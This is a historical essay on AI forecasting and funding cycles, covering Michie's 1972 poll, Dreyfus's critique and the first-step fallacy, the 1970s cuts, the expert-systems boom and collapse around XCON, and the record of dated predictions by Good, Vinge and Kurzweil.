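The best evidence about the field as a whole is a poll from 1972. Donald Michie, who headed an AI laboratory at Edinburgh, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would show the intelligence of an adult human. Muehlhauser reports that 27 per cent of those who answered expected it within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later. (Rounding brings the total to 101.) *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives Michie's results as 0, 1, 17, 19 and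 25 per cent for five periods. These add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people, which would make the corresponding shares 29, 31 and 40 per cent.

About three-quarters of these computer scientists expected to wait more than 20 years, and the median answer fell between 1992 and 2022. That was much longer than the decade Simon had predicted. However, Michie took his poll after several years of disappointments, so it can't show what the same people would have answered in 1960. He also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

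### Why the programs stalled

Many early AI programs worked by search. Such a program listed the moves it could make, then the moves it could make after each of those, and continued until it found a sequence that reached the goal. With 10 choices at each of 10 steps, there are 10^10 sequences, or ten billion. With 20 steps there are 10^20, ten billion times as many. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion.

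Suppose a computer could check a million sequences a second, which is generous for the 1960s:

| Steps | Time with 10 choices at each step | Time with 3 choices at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 hours | Less than a tenth of a second |
| 20 | 3 million years | 58 minutes |
| 30 | 30 million billion years | 6.5 years |

With 10 choices at each step, a computer a million times as fast can look only six steps further in the same time. This limits how much of the early failure Moravec can blame on slow machines. A chess program plays better if it can look even slightly further ahead, but six more steps are little help to a program whose goal is a hundred steps away.

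The usual remedy was a heuristic, a rule of thumb for ignoring unpromising choices. If a heuristic reduces ten choices to three, as in the table's last column, the explosion still comes, but later. The heuristic can also discard the right choice. If it keeps the right one 95 per cent of the time at each step, it will keep the whole right sequence of 20 choices only about 36 per cent of the time. A chess program that never searches queen sacrifices saves a lot of time but misses some wins that depend on them. Newell once suggested that a program should occasionally look at queen sacrifices at random. Dreyfus replied that it should look at them when the position makes them relevant, and nobody knew how to write a rule for that.

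Researchers could also limit the possibilities a program had to consider by giving it a very small world. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, held typed conversations in English about a simulated table of coloured blocks. A user could tell it to put a pyramid on a block, refer to the pyramid afterwards as "it", and ask why the program had moved something. SHRDLU could do this because it had a complete description of its world, which contained little more than the shapes, sizes, colours and positions of a few objects. Describing a kitchen as completely would have meant writing down an enormous number of facts, which the program would then have had to search.

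Danny Hillis, later a computer designer, visited the MIT laboratory as a first-year student in 1974 and found it growing explosively. When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, and he recalled that the simple demonstrations had "turned out to be just that".

In the 1970s computer scientists also found a mathematical reason for the difficulty. According to Haigh's column, AI researchers applied new methods for measuring how hard a problem is and found that their key problems in planning, learning and reasoning were "NP-complete (or worse)". Making a school timetable is a typical NP-complete problem. Anyone can quickly check whether a finished timetable has clashes, but every known method for making one without clashes takes exponentially longer in the worst cases as the school grows. A fast method for one NP-complete problem could be adapted to solve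 all the others quickly, but most experts believe none exists.

This ended the hope that one clever trick would make general problem-solving easy, but it didn't show that human-level AI was impossible. The mathematics also applies to brains, and people manage by finding timetables that are good enough and avoiding the worst cases.

### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

Dreyfus, then a philosopher at MIT, wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation, a research institute where Newell and Simon had begun their work together. He found that work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had in each case started well but soon run into unexpected difficulties.

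Dreyfus enjoyed tracing how reports of success had become exaggerated. A reviewer had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that he said the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed. Dreyfus looked up the theorem, which was one of the first in Euclid: a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. Pappus had published the same proof around AD 300. The program's author, Herbert Gelernter, had written in 1960 that hardly any expert doubted machines would be proving interesting theorems about numbers by 1963.

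Researchers of the time defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal. Dreyfus wrote that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. This error is called the first-step fallacy, a name Dreyfus later credited to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation. Bar-Hillel had seen his colleagues solve many problems in their first year and conclude that a working system was near, although they had solved only the easiest ones.

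Some first steps do lead to the goal. The Wright brothers' first flight lasted 12 seconds, and aeroplanes crossed the Atlantic within 16 years. Nobody can tell whether a first step will lead to the goal by how impressive it is. A more useful guide is how the difficulty grows as the task gets larger, and for programs that worked by search it grew exponentially.

Dreyfus thought people avoided the explosion by thinking in a different way. A chess player notices that a rook looks weak and only then starts to calculate, without first checking every piece. Someone betting on a horse race usually considers age, jockey and past results, but would also take account of the news that a horse was allergic to goldenrod. A computer would have to examine every fact that might matter, and the list has no end, or else leave some out and sometimes be wrong. He used this idea to sort intelligent activities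 into four kinds:

| Kind of activity | Examples | Dreyfus's verdict in 1965 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rote association | Word-by-word translation | Programmable | Programs already did it |
| Simple formal problems | Draughts, noughts and crosses | Programmable | Programs now play both perfectly |
| Complex formal problems | Chess, Go | Programmable only to a small extent | Programs beat the chess champion in 1997 and one of the best Go players in 2016 |
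| Everyday, informal activity | Ordinary language, riddles, distorted patterns | Impossible for a digital computer | Language models translate, converse and answer riddles |

He was right in the first two rows, and in the last two he was right for decades and then wrong. In his lecture notes *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) judged that neural networks outperformed people in three of the four areas where Dreyfus saw stagnation, all except problem solving. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make that exception hard to maintain.

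The AI researchers' fullest answer to Dreyfus was *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), a memo written at MIT by Seymour Papert, a mathematician in Minsky's group. Papert was openly furious at what he considered slander of Simon. He reported with pleasure that a program had beaten Dreyfus at chess while one of Dreyfus's papers was in press. More seriously, he complained that Dreyfus concluded that no method could work whenever one method failed, and never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. In Papert's words, Dreyfus's theory of computation had room for "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'".

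Papert's complaint about size has held up best. Later chess programs won largely by the brute search that Dreyfus thought hopeless, on machines far more than a million times as fast as those of his day. But Papert also insisted there was "no stagnation", and Dreyfus's view of translation and general problem-solving proved more accurate over the next ten years.

Muehlhauser expected to side with the researchers until he read Dreyfus's original text and decided that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He thinks Dreyfus used "digital computer" to mean one running symbolic AI. That reading is too kind, because Dreyfus also wrote that intelligent machines would in the long run have to be "non-digital automata". Dreyfus quoted Shannon's suggestion of a computer in which no single component has a simple job, and took it to require a new kind of machine.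 Today's neural networks fit Shannon's description well, but they run on digital chips. Dreyfus saw what symbolic AI lacked and wrongly concluded that no digital computer could supply it.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines Dreyfus's critique as one of five famous predictions. *AI prediction case study 2* draws the modest lesson that computer scientists in 1965 should have allowed that he might be partly right, and then watched whether difficulties kept following successes.

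### The funding cuts

Machine translation lost its funding first. In 1954, researchers at Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated 49 selected Russian sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words, and newspapers took this as a sign that the problem was nearly solved. By 1964, five American agencies had spent about $16 million on the research. The programs could look up words, but they could not choose between a word's meanings because they had no information about the subject of the sentence.

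The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA asked a committee of scientists to review machine translation research. In 1966 the committee reported that no machine could translate general scientific text and that none was likely to soon. Human translators were cheaper, faster and more accurate. In this case, the government stopped funding the research as a direct result of a failed promise.

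The British cut is less straightforward. In 1972 the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to review AI. He divided the field into practical automation, the study of the brain, and a "bridge" between the two, which was largely robot building. He supported the first two and thought the third had failed, mainly because of the combinatorial explosion. After he reported in 1973, the British government ended support for AI in nearly all universities.

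According to Haigh, the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, where the staff were quarrelling. The council already wanted to make a cut, so the closure of British laboratories is weak evidence about how AI was doing. Lighthill's technical argument is stronger evidence. McCarthy, who debated him at the Royal Institution, replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. This was true, but they had not found a general way round it.

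In the United States, ARPA supported AI through the 1960s without formal competition or any promise of specific results. It reportedly spent more on the field than the rest of the world put together, mostly at MIT and Stanford. During the Vietnam War, many Americans came to feel that the military had too much influence over universities, and in 1973 Congress responded by prohibiting the agency from funding research without a direct military use. The ban affected basic research in general, and it would have hurt the AI laboratories even if their programs had worked.

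The laboratories' promises made things worse. Moravec recalled that researchers promised the agency more than they could deliver, then felt unable to promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more. In 1974 the agency cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year at Carnegie Mellon. It had hoped for a system that could obey a pilot's spoken commands, but the one it got understood English only if the speaker used the words in a particular order.

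Neural network research had its own funding cut. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published a book proving that simple networks could not do certain things, and funding soon fell to almost nothing. Networks with more layers could overcome these limits, but nobody yet knew how to train them. When the pessimists of the 1970s gave up on methods that deserved to be abandoned, they also gave up on neural networks, from which today's AI developed.

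### Whether the 1970s had an AI winter

Haigh thinks there was no AI winter between 1974 and 1980, the period popular histories usually describe as the first one. He cites the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society. It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. That is growth of about 23 per cent a year in what should have been the worst years, slightly faster than in the four years before. The society as a whole grew by less than 50 per cent between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

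Haigh argues that the usual story reflects the experience of the people who told it. The cuts hit a few famous laboratories hardest, and people from those laboratories gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs. Meanwhile, AI spread to many universities that had never had large military contracts.

Membership of a society indicates some interest in a field, but a student can join for a small fee. It doesn't show how much grant funding the field received. Haigh gives no total for AI funding in the 1970s, and he only suspects that figures for students, researchers and publications would show the same growth. But the historians Muehlhauser consulted disagree about whether overall funding fell. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, calls the decade from about 1975 "boomtimes" and thinks that hopes for useful applications kept overall funding up.

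On this evidence, funding fell sharply in Britain, in machine translation, in neural networks and at some leading American laboratories, but interest in AI kept growing. The 1970s therefore meet only half the definition of an AI winter. That leaves the late 1980s as the only clear case for people who argue that today's excitement must end in a winter because the last two waves did.

The evidence that the predictions failed is much stronger than the evidence for an AI winter. Haigh notes that computer scientists also made very optimistic forecasts about graphics, databases and communication by computer, and that later systems surpassed those forecasts. AI's methods, by contrast, conspicuously failed to deliver what Simon had promised. By the mid-1970s most AI researchers accepted that human-level AI would be very hard. Many stopped trying to build general problem-solvers and began writing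 programs that contained detailed knowledge of one narrow subject.

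## The expert-systems boom of the 1980s and its collapse

These narrower programs, called expert systems, gave AI its first large commercial market. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. By the early 1990s, most of the industry's best-known companies had failed or were looking for other products to sell.

Expert systems were based on a lesson from AI's first twenty years, that "intelligence requires knowledge". Elaine Rich counted this among the field's few firm results in a 1983 textbook, which Haigh quotes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM).

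### How an expert system works

An expert system consists of a set of if-then rules and an inference engine, which is a general program that applies the rules to the facts of a case. A "knowledge engineer" gets the rules by interviewing specialists. The engineer drafts some rules, runs them on test cases, traces each mistake back through the rules that produced it, and asks the specialists what to change.

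Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford wrote one of the best-known early systems, Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections. The group then removed the medical rules and kept the inference engine, so other people could load it with rules about other subjects. Companies later sold these empty engines, called shells. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a highly skilled professional.

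An ordinary payroll program also contains a specialist's knowledge, in the form of tax rules, but it can use them for only one purpose. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik point out in *Expert Systems* (1986) that programmers would have to recode the program before it could give tax advice, such as how much an employee would save by claiming two more deductions. If programmers keep the rules separate from the program that applies them, they can in principle use the same rules for both payroll and tax advice.

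Here is a very small expert system for cars that won't start:

1. If the starter motor does not turn and the headlights are dim, the battery is flat.
2. If the battery is flat and more than five years old, the battery is worn out.
3. If the battery is worn out, recommend a new one.

A driver reports a silent starter motor, dim headlights and a six-year-old battery. At first only rule 1 fits these facts, so the engine adds "the battery is flat" to its list. Now rule 2 fits, and the engine adds "the battery is worn out". Then rule 3 fits, and the program recommends a new battery. If the driver asks why, the program can print the three rules it used. Some engines instead work backward from a possible conclusion and prompt the user for any missing facts.

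Suppose another car has the same symptoms and a battery of the same age, but the cause is a corroded cable. A mechanic would probably see the corrosion on opening the bonnet. The program recommends a new battery, without qualification, because none of its rules mentions cables. The program's owner can add "and the cable is sound" to rule 1, but the program will still give poor advice about a car whose boot light stays on all night, since the light will drain the new battery too.

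Researchers call such programs brittle because they work well on the cases their designers foresaw but can make absurd mistakes on anything else. Dreyfus's horse that was allergic to goldenrod was an early example of this problem. Expert systems avoided it only where few facts might matter.

### XCON, the showpiece

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let its customers choose the parts of their computers, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. Somebody had to check that each order was complete and work out where every board, cable and cabinet would go. DEC had tried several times to write an ordinary program for this and failed. In December 1978 it began working with John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote an expert system called R1, later known as XCON.

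John McDermott (1980) reported in *R1* that he had extracted 480 rules from DEC's specialists. Of these, 96 covered when to start some part of the job, and the other 384 covered how to extend a partly finished layout. Nobody had written much of this knowledge down before. One rule, much simplified, was that if the next board to be placed connects terminals and has a free slot but no assigned panel space, the program should check the panel space first. When several rules fitted, the engine gave priority to the one that matched more of the facts, on the assumption that somebody had written it for that special case.

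A typical order took XCON about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible choices at each. A blind search would have to cover 3^1000 sequences, a number with 478 digits. XCON hardly searched, because its rules were enough to pick an acceptable choice at each step, and it never had to go back. At about 0.15 seconds a step, it finished an order in two and a half minutes. This avoided the combinatorial explosion that had defeated the programs of the 1960s, but only in jobs where a specialist could say what to do next.

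John McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, gives an unusually frank account of how the program grew:

| Date | Rules in the program | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | A prototype could handle simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Specialists had corrected its mistakes on harder orders |
| June 1980 | 500 | His team had rewritten it and removed duplication |
| December 1980 | 850 | It could also plan floor layouts and meet customers' special requirements |

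(These totals include housekeeping rules, such as those for looking up components.)

In April 1979 he guessed that the prototype had about half the knowledge it needed, but its knowledge tripled over the next five months. Handling special cases took twice as many rules as the basic job. That autumn, six specialists checked its work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and DEC put it to work in January 1980. People at DEC expected it to get at least 90 per cent of orders right soon. But from May to December, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. Roughly two-fifths of those reports came from typing errors or from staff misreading the output, so about a quarter of orders had real faults. The 50 test orders had been far too few to reveal the gaps in the program's knowledge.

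DEC kept adding rules, and the program became a success. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy and was saving the company about $25 million a year. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system together saved more than $40 million a year.

Haigh found this story in almost every textbook and magazine article about expert systems, but XCON was not typical. John McDermott thought his team had been lucky in its choice of task, which he called "a perfect size". They had almost started with an older line of DEC computers, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer rules for combining them. If they had, he believed, DEC would probably never have adopted the program.

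Most other systems saved much less. According to the textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use, which saved an estimated $10 million a year. That is an average of $100,000 per system, which might have paid for one or two specialists at the time.

### Japan, Feigenbaum and the race to respond

Governments paid for much of the boom because they were afraid of Japan. In 1982 the Japanese Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which people credited with the country's success in steel, cars and electronics, began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. The project's stated aims included machines that could hold conversations, translate languages, interpret pictures and reason like people. The machines would run logic programs, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer proves what follows from them.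 The designers wanted the machines to perform between 100 million and a billion logical steps a second, when a typical workstation managed about 100,000.

Feigenbaum used the project to campaign for an American response. He warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless the government spent heavily on expert systems. He called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". The campaign was very successful, even though Feigenbaum co-founded three companies in the field and was not a neutral adviser.

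American companies set up a joint research organisation, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). The Pentagon's research agency, by then renamed DARPA, started the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and had spent $100 million on it by 1985. Britain put £350 million into the Alvey programme, which restored AI funding ten years after the Lighthill report. DARPA promised Congress direct military uses, including self-driving vehicles. It assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and only needed faster computers.

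Two companies that came out of MIT sold Lisp machines, computers built for AI programs. Most American AI programs were written in Lisp, a language that checks the type of its data while a program runs. These checks could make a simple addition take five times as long on an ordinary computer, but a Lisp machine did them at the same time as the addition. Early models cost about $70,000, and manufacturers had sold perhaps 7,000 Lisp machines in all by 1988.

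The most ambitious project of the period was Cyc, which Doug Lenat led at MCC. Lenat wanted to fix the brittleness of expert systems by writing down common sense, adding what everybody knows about cars, nights and lights to what a mechanic knows about batteries. He estimated that entering an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge by hand would take about 2,000 person-years. After that, he expected Cyc to have enough knowledge to learn everything else by reading books and newspapers.

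### The 1984 panel on the "AI winter"

At its 1984 annual meeting, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel discussion on whether the boom would end badly. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) reproduces the transcript. Drew McDermott of Yale chaired the panel, and John McDermott, who wrote XCON, also spoke.

Drew McDermott described a worst case in which, within five years, the big government projects failed, companies lost interest and nobody could get money for AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", a play on "nuclear winter", the global cooling that some scientists expected to follow a nuclear war. He thought neither this scenario nor a milder version was very likely, but he wanted researchers to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

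Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried, and explained how it might happen. Large companies were setting up AI groups faster than universities could train people, so they staffed the groups with employees who had read a book about AI. These groups would produce less than their employers expected, and the heads of the companies would complain to senior people at the Defense Department. Schank also recalled meeting a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-systems companies and believed that an expert system already contained everything a person knows.

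B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University complained that people saw a few working systems and concluded that "all it takes is more of the same", such as 30,000 rules or a faster computer. Their reasoning repeated the first-step fallacy about ten years after the field had supposedly learned to avoid it.

Other speakers were calmer. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected many failures and a shake-out among companies, but thought there would be enough successes to keep the money coming. Asked whether DARPA might drop speech research again as it had in the 1970s, he put the chances at "nil". John McDermott expected disappointed customers to become better informed rather than turn against AI. When somebody in the audience asked which expert systems besides his own had succeeded, he named several, but admitted that he did not know how much their owners used them or how much money the systems saved.

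| Drew McDermott's worst case for 1989 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles don't work | DARPA abandoned its self-driving land vehicle at the end of 1987 and turned to high-performance computing, though its speech research went well |
| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere and Japan's government immediately leaves computing | The project missed its main goals and had no commercial success, but the government paid for it into the 1990s |
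| Every start-up fails | Most Lisp companies had failed by the early 1990s, and a few firms survived by changing their products |
| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and other large companies lose interest | Texas Instruments and Xerox, among others, left the field |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | DARPA made deep cuts from 1987, but in South Korea funding for AI rose |
| Researchers rename their projects | Many did, using names such as "machine learning" and "informatics", and some still avoided "AI" in the 2000s |

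He was wrong only where he used words like "every" and "immediately". Interest fell along with funding. Haigh reports that by 2010 the term "artificial intelligence" appeared in English-language texts less than a third as often as at its 1980s peak. Unlike the 1970s, this period clearly meets both halves of the definition of an AI winter, at least in America and Britain.

The researchers on the panel knew the history of their field, and one of them described the coming collapse almost step by step. Their knowledge did not prevent it, because no single researcher could control what companies expected or what salesmen promised. Knowing about past hype therefore does little to protect a field from more of it.

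### Why the boom ended

The market for Lisp machines collapsed first, in 1987. Ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems had become fast enough to run Lisp well, and some desktop computers could match the specialised machines at a much lower price. A hardware market worth about half a billion dollars largely disappeared within a year. The collapse is weak evidence about whether AI worked, since customers could run the same programs on the cheaper computers. Makers of specialised hardware can fail when general-purpose hardware improves, even if demand for the software is strong.

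Demand for the software was not strong, however, mainly because expert systems were expensive to maintain. Every new product, regulation or way of working required new rules, and the programs could not learn them. John McDermott reported that XCON was easy to extend, but that adding rules one at a time made it hard for people to follow. His team rewrote it in 1980, and he expected that it would need rewriting again. He blamed this partly on researchers' "current ignorance of how to build programs that can learn".

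By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems and the computers they ran on. At $100,000 each, the staff would have cost about $6 million a year, which XCON's savings would easily have covered. But a single full-time employee at that cost would have cancelled out the $100,000 that a typical DuPont system saved. XCON made sense because DEC sold many thousands of expensive computers and faced similar questions with each one. Few other companies had a problem as repetitive and as valuable to solve.

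Companies also struggled to find specialists who could maintain the software. They had bought it to reduce their dependence on scarce experts, but these specialists were scarce too, and the boom had pushed up their wages. At the panel, Schank described a DARPA official who had more research money than researchers to give it to.

Public money ran short because the American government was cutting its budget, most of the Strategic Computing projects had disappointed, and the new head of DARPA's computing office, who took over in 1987, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming". But work that DARPA funded at Carnegie Mellon became an important basis for later self-driving vehicles, and a military planning program called DART reportedly saved enough money during the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything the agency had ever spent on AI.

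*NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025) summarises a somewhat different explanation from the computer scientist James Hendler. Hendler blames cheap hardware, but also the American funding cuts of the 1970s, which he thinks took five to ten years to have their full effect because existing projects continued. He also thinks that AI researchers "disowned" expert systems just as industry was using them successfully. The delayed effect of the cuts is hard to reconcile with the large amount of new money after 1983, though it may help explain the shortage of trained people. There is better evidence that researchers disowned expert systems. Schank told the panel that companies' products were only "derivatives" of AI, and Chandrasekaran thought that AI might be better off if these products became a separate business. To some extent they did, as rule-based software continued to work inside ordinary business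 programs and AI got little credit for it.

Moravec's explanation, that computers were too slow, fits some of these failures better than others. By his figures, most AI researchers' computers in the 1980s were far too slow to steer a vehicle along a road, so DARPA's vehicle may well have been too early. But XCON ran fast enough to be useful on the computers of 1980, and a computer a thousand times faster would have made the same mistakes. The main limit on expert systems was the work people had to do to find, write and maintain the rules.

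### Relational databases, which did not collapse

Relational databases came onto the market in the same years and are still widely used. A relational database stores information in tables and lets people ask for what they want, such as all customers in Leeds who owe more than £100, without telling the computer how to find it.

Haigh points out that the expert-systems and relational-database industries looked similar at first. Each started from a bold idea that many people thought impractical. Researchers then built impressive prototypes and won Turing Awards, the highest prize in computer science, and start-ups with close ties to universities sold the results. But relational databases became standard in business, and Oracle, their best-known vendor, is now one of the most successful companies in the world. Haigh argues that most expert-system companies disappeared because their customers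 could not develop the skills to use the software.

The difference is probably that the maker of a relational database could solve the hard part, finding the right records quickly, once for every customer. The program works without any information about what the records mean. The hard part of an expert system was the knowledge itself, which shells did not include. Each customer had to interview its own specialists, write its own rules and keep them up to date, so one company's work did little to reduce the next one's.

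Ambitious claims and eager investors are not enough to make a technology fail, since the database companies had both and survived. Predicting which boom will last requires looking at how the cost of each new use changes after the first few succeed.

### Whether the boom promised human-level AI

Muehlhauser thinks this boom was mainly about narrow products, partly because so few people published forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. A collection of such forecasts that he examined has only three from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. Both men extrapolated computer power until it matched an estimate of the brain's, and their forecasts had little to do with expert systems. Muehlhauser admits that the collection may be missing others, since it consists largely of forecasts that were easy to find, but three is very few for a period that included a boom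 worth billions of dollars.

Journalists were also surprisingly careful. The 1982 *Fortune* article that warned of the first-step fallacy opened by comparing genuine machine intelligence with the Industrial Revolution, but most of it described how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. It concluded that computer "thought" would take many more years to rise above "the idiot level". Two years later, the same writer predicted that expert systems would outperform human experts in only a few very specialised jobs.

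John McDermott, who dealt with customers, said on the 1984 panel that he met people with vague science-fiction ideas about computers, but that they never expected a program to replace them at their own work within weeks. When they discussed a particular system, he was often the one suggesting a grander role for it. M. Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for the magazine *Science*, had the same experience with members of the public. McDermott had an interest in playing down the danger of a backlash, and somebody in the audience objected that companies did have high expectations, but these were for the software they hoped to produce, not for machines with human intelligence.

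Feigenbaum's claims are weaker evidence for the other side than they first appear, because the abilities of separate expert systems don't add up. Even if a program with a few hundred rules can match a professional, building one for each profession would not produce human-level AI. None of the programs could use what the others contain or take on a job that nobody has written rules for.

Japan's Fifth Generation project is a stronger counterexample. The government set a ten-year timetable for a machine that would converse, translate, interpret pictures and reason like a person, which covers most of what people mean by human-level AI. However, the engineers' targets were mostly for speed and logic programming, and nothing in their technical plan could have achieved the much broader public aims. They built several parallel computers, along with programs for legal reasoning and theorem proving,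 but ordinary workstations soon outperformed their hardware.

Cyc is the best evidence against Muehlhauser's view, because Lenat had an actual plan for reaching general intelligence. People would enter knowledge by hand until the program could gather more for itself, and it would then need them less and less, much like a small-scale intelligence explosion. Cyc's owners have now collected 30 million rules, but the program never took over the work. Haigh thinks this was partly because nobody could make so much knowledge consistent. Cyc's failure is direct evidence against reaching human-level AI through hand-written rules.

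Muehlhauser is therefore right about the companies and their customers, who made up most of the boom, but his description does not fit Cyc or the public aims of the Japanese project. Critics who say that the 1980s broke a promise of human-level AI rely on these two exceptions. The rest of the industry promised only programs that could each do one specialist's job at a reasonable cost. The boom still ended in the worst AI winter on record, so a future AI winter would not, by itself, be evidence that human-level AI is impossible or even far away.

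## How dated forecasts of human-level AI have fared

The founders of AI made the most famous forecasts, but dozens of other people have since put a date on human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied a database of 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had collected them from the literature. Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. AI researchers, programmers and others with relevant expertise made 62 of the dated predictions, and journalists, writers and amateurs made the other 33.

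### What the old forecasts have in common

Many forecasters had not named a single year, so Armstrong picked one for each of them. He took the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave an even chance, or the median answer of a group of experts. If a forecaster gave a date only for a machine somewhat below or above human level, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

Some forecasts can't be assigned a single date without guessing. In the abstract of his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". This could mean 2023, if thirty years is a deadline, or 2008, if it is a range and we take the midpoint. The body of the essay gives a different range, 2005 to 2030, with a midpoint of about 2017.

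Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 expert predictions of human-level AI with 33 by non-experts. The experts' dates often differed by fifty years. The most popular choice was about twenty years away, with 21 of the expert predictions (34 per cent) and 13 of the others (39 per cent) falling 16 to 25 years after the date of writing. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise had improved the predictions, but since nobody could yet check most of the dates, they showed only that experts and non-experts make similar predictions.

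A cynical explanation for predicting AI in twenty years is that this is near enough to make a forecaster's work seem important and far enough away that nobody will expose the mistake during the forecaster's career. In 2007, Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine suggested another explanation, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. He called this the Maes-Garreau law. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Some believers may well hope that AI will let them live for ever, but that hope does not seem to determine the dates they predict.

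Armstrong and Sotala also explain why experts might be bad at forecasting human-level AI. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they do the same task repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicts human-level AI is predicting a single event and may never find out.

New ideas are also harder to predict than routine work. Armstrong and Sotala's example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They asked how anyone could estimate when mathematicians would prove it, and thought its age suggested that a proof was not imminent. In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that one of Anthropic's mathematicians claimed to have proved it with Claude, the company's AI. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities,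 which maintain a language for computer-checked proofs, certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Muehlhauser warns against reading much into the pattern of old forecasts. He sorted 65 forecasts from a collection that grew out of the same search. Five came from AI's founders, 18 from futurists who had been in touch with one another since the 1990s, mostly through mailing lists, and 23 from interviews that a transhumanist named Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Those three groups account for 46 of the 65, or about 70 per cent. (He lists 29 others, which must be a slip for 19.)

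If 18 people argue with each other for years and then name similar dates, their forecasts are closer to one opinion than to 18. The people who built the collection also moved in the same circles as many of the forecasters, and their institute had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. People in university machine-learning departments might have found quite different dates, so the preference for twenty years may be specific to one community rather than shared by AI researchers in general.

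### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

I. J. Good, who first described the intelligence explosion, gave at least four dates for it or for the machine that would cause it. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or 13 to 30 years. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. In 1965 he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not within the twentieth century, and by 1970 he expected it in about 1994, give or take ten years.

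In 1962, Good reasoned that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought that engineers could then probably build one with the intelligence of a baby for many times the money, and a baby Newton for slightly more. They could educate this machine and ask it to design a better one. This is close to a pure case of the first-step fallacy, since nobody had yet built a machine with a lizard's intelligence. Good gave a wide range for the cost, from about $50 million to $5 billion, but a single year for the date.

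Armstrong and Sotala quote Kurzweil as saying that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, and an archived version of Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* gives his date for the singularity as about 2045. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Alan Turing, who proposed the test in 1950, expected machines to fool judges 30 per cent of the time by 2000.

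| Forecaster | Made in | Prediction | Date | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | Machines fool 30 per cent of judges | 2000 | Missed |
| Good | 1959 | Useful artificial brain | 1972 to 1989 | Missed |
| Good | 1962 | Intelligence explosion | 1978 | Missed |
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | By the end of 2000 | Missed |
| Good | 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | Missed |
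| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 or earlier | Machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Singularity | 2045 | Open |

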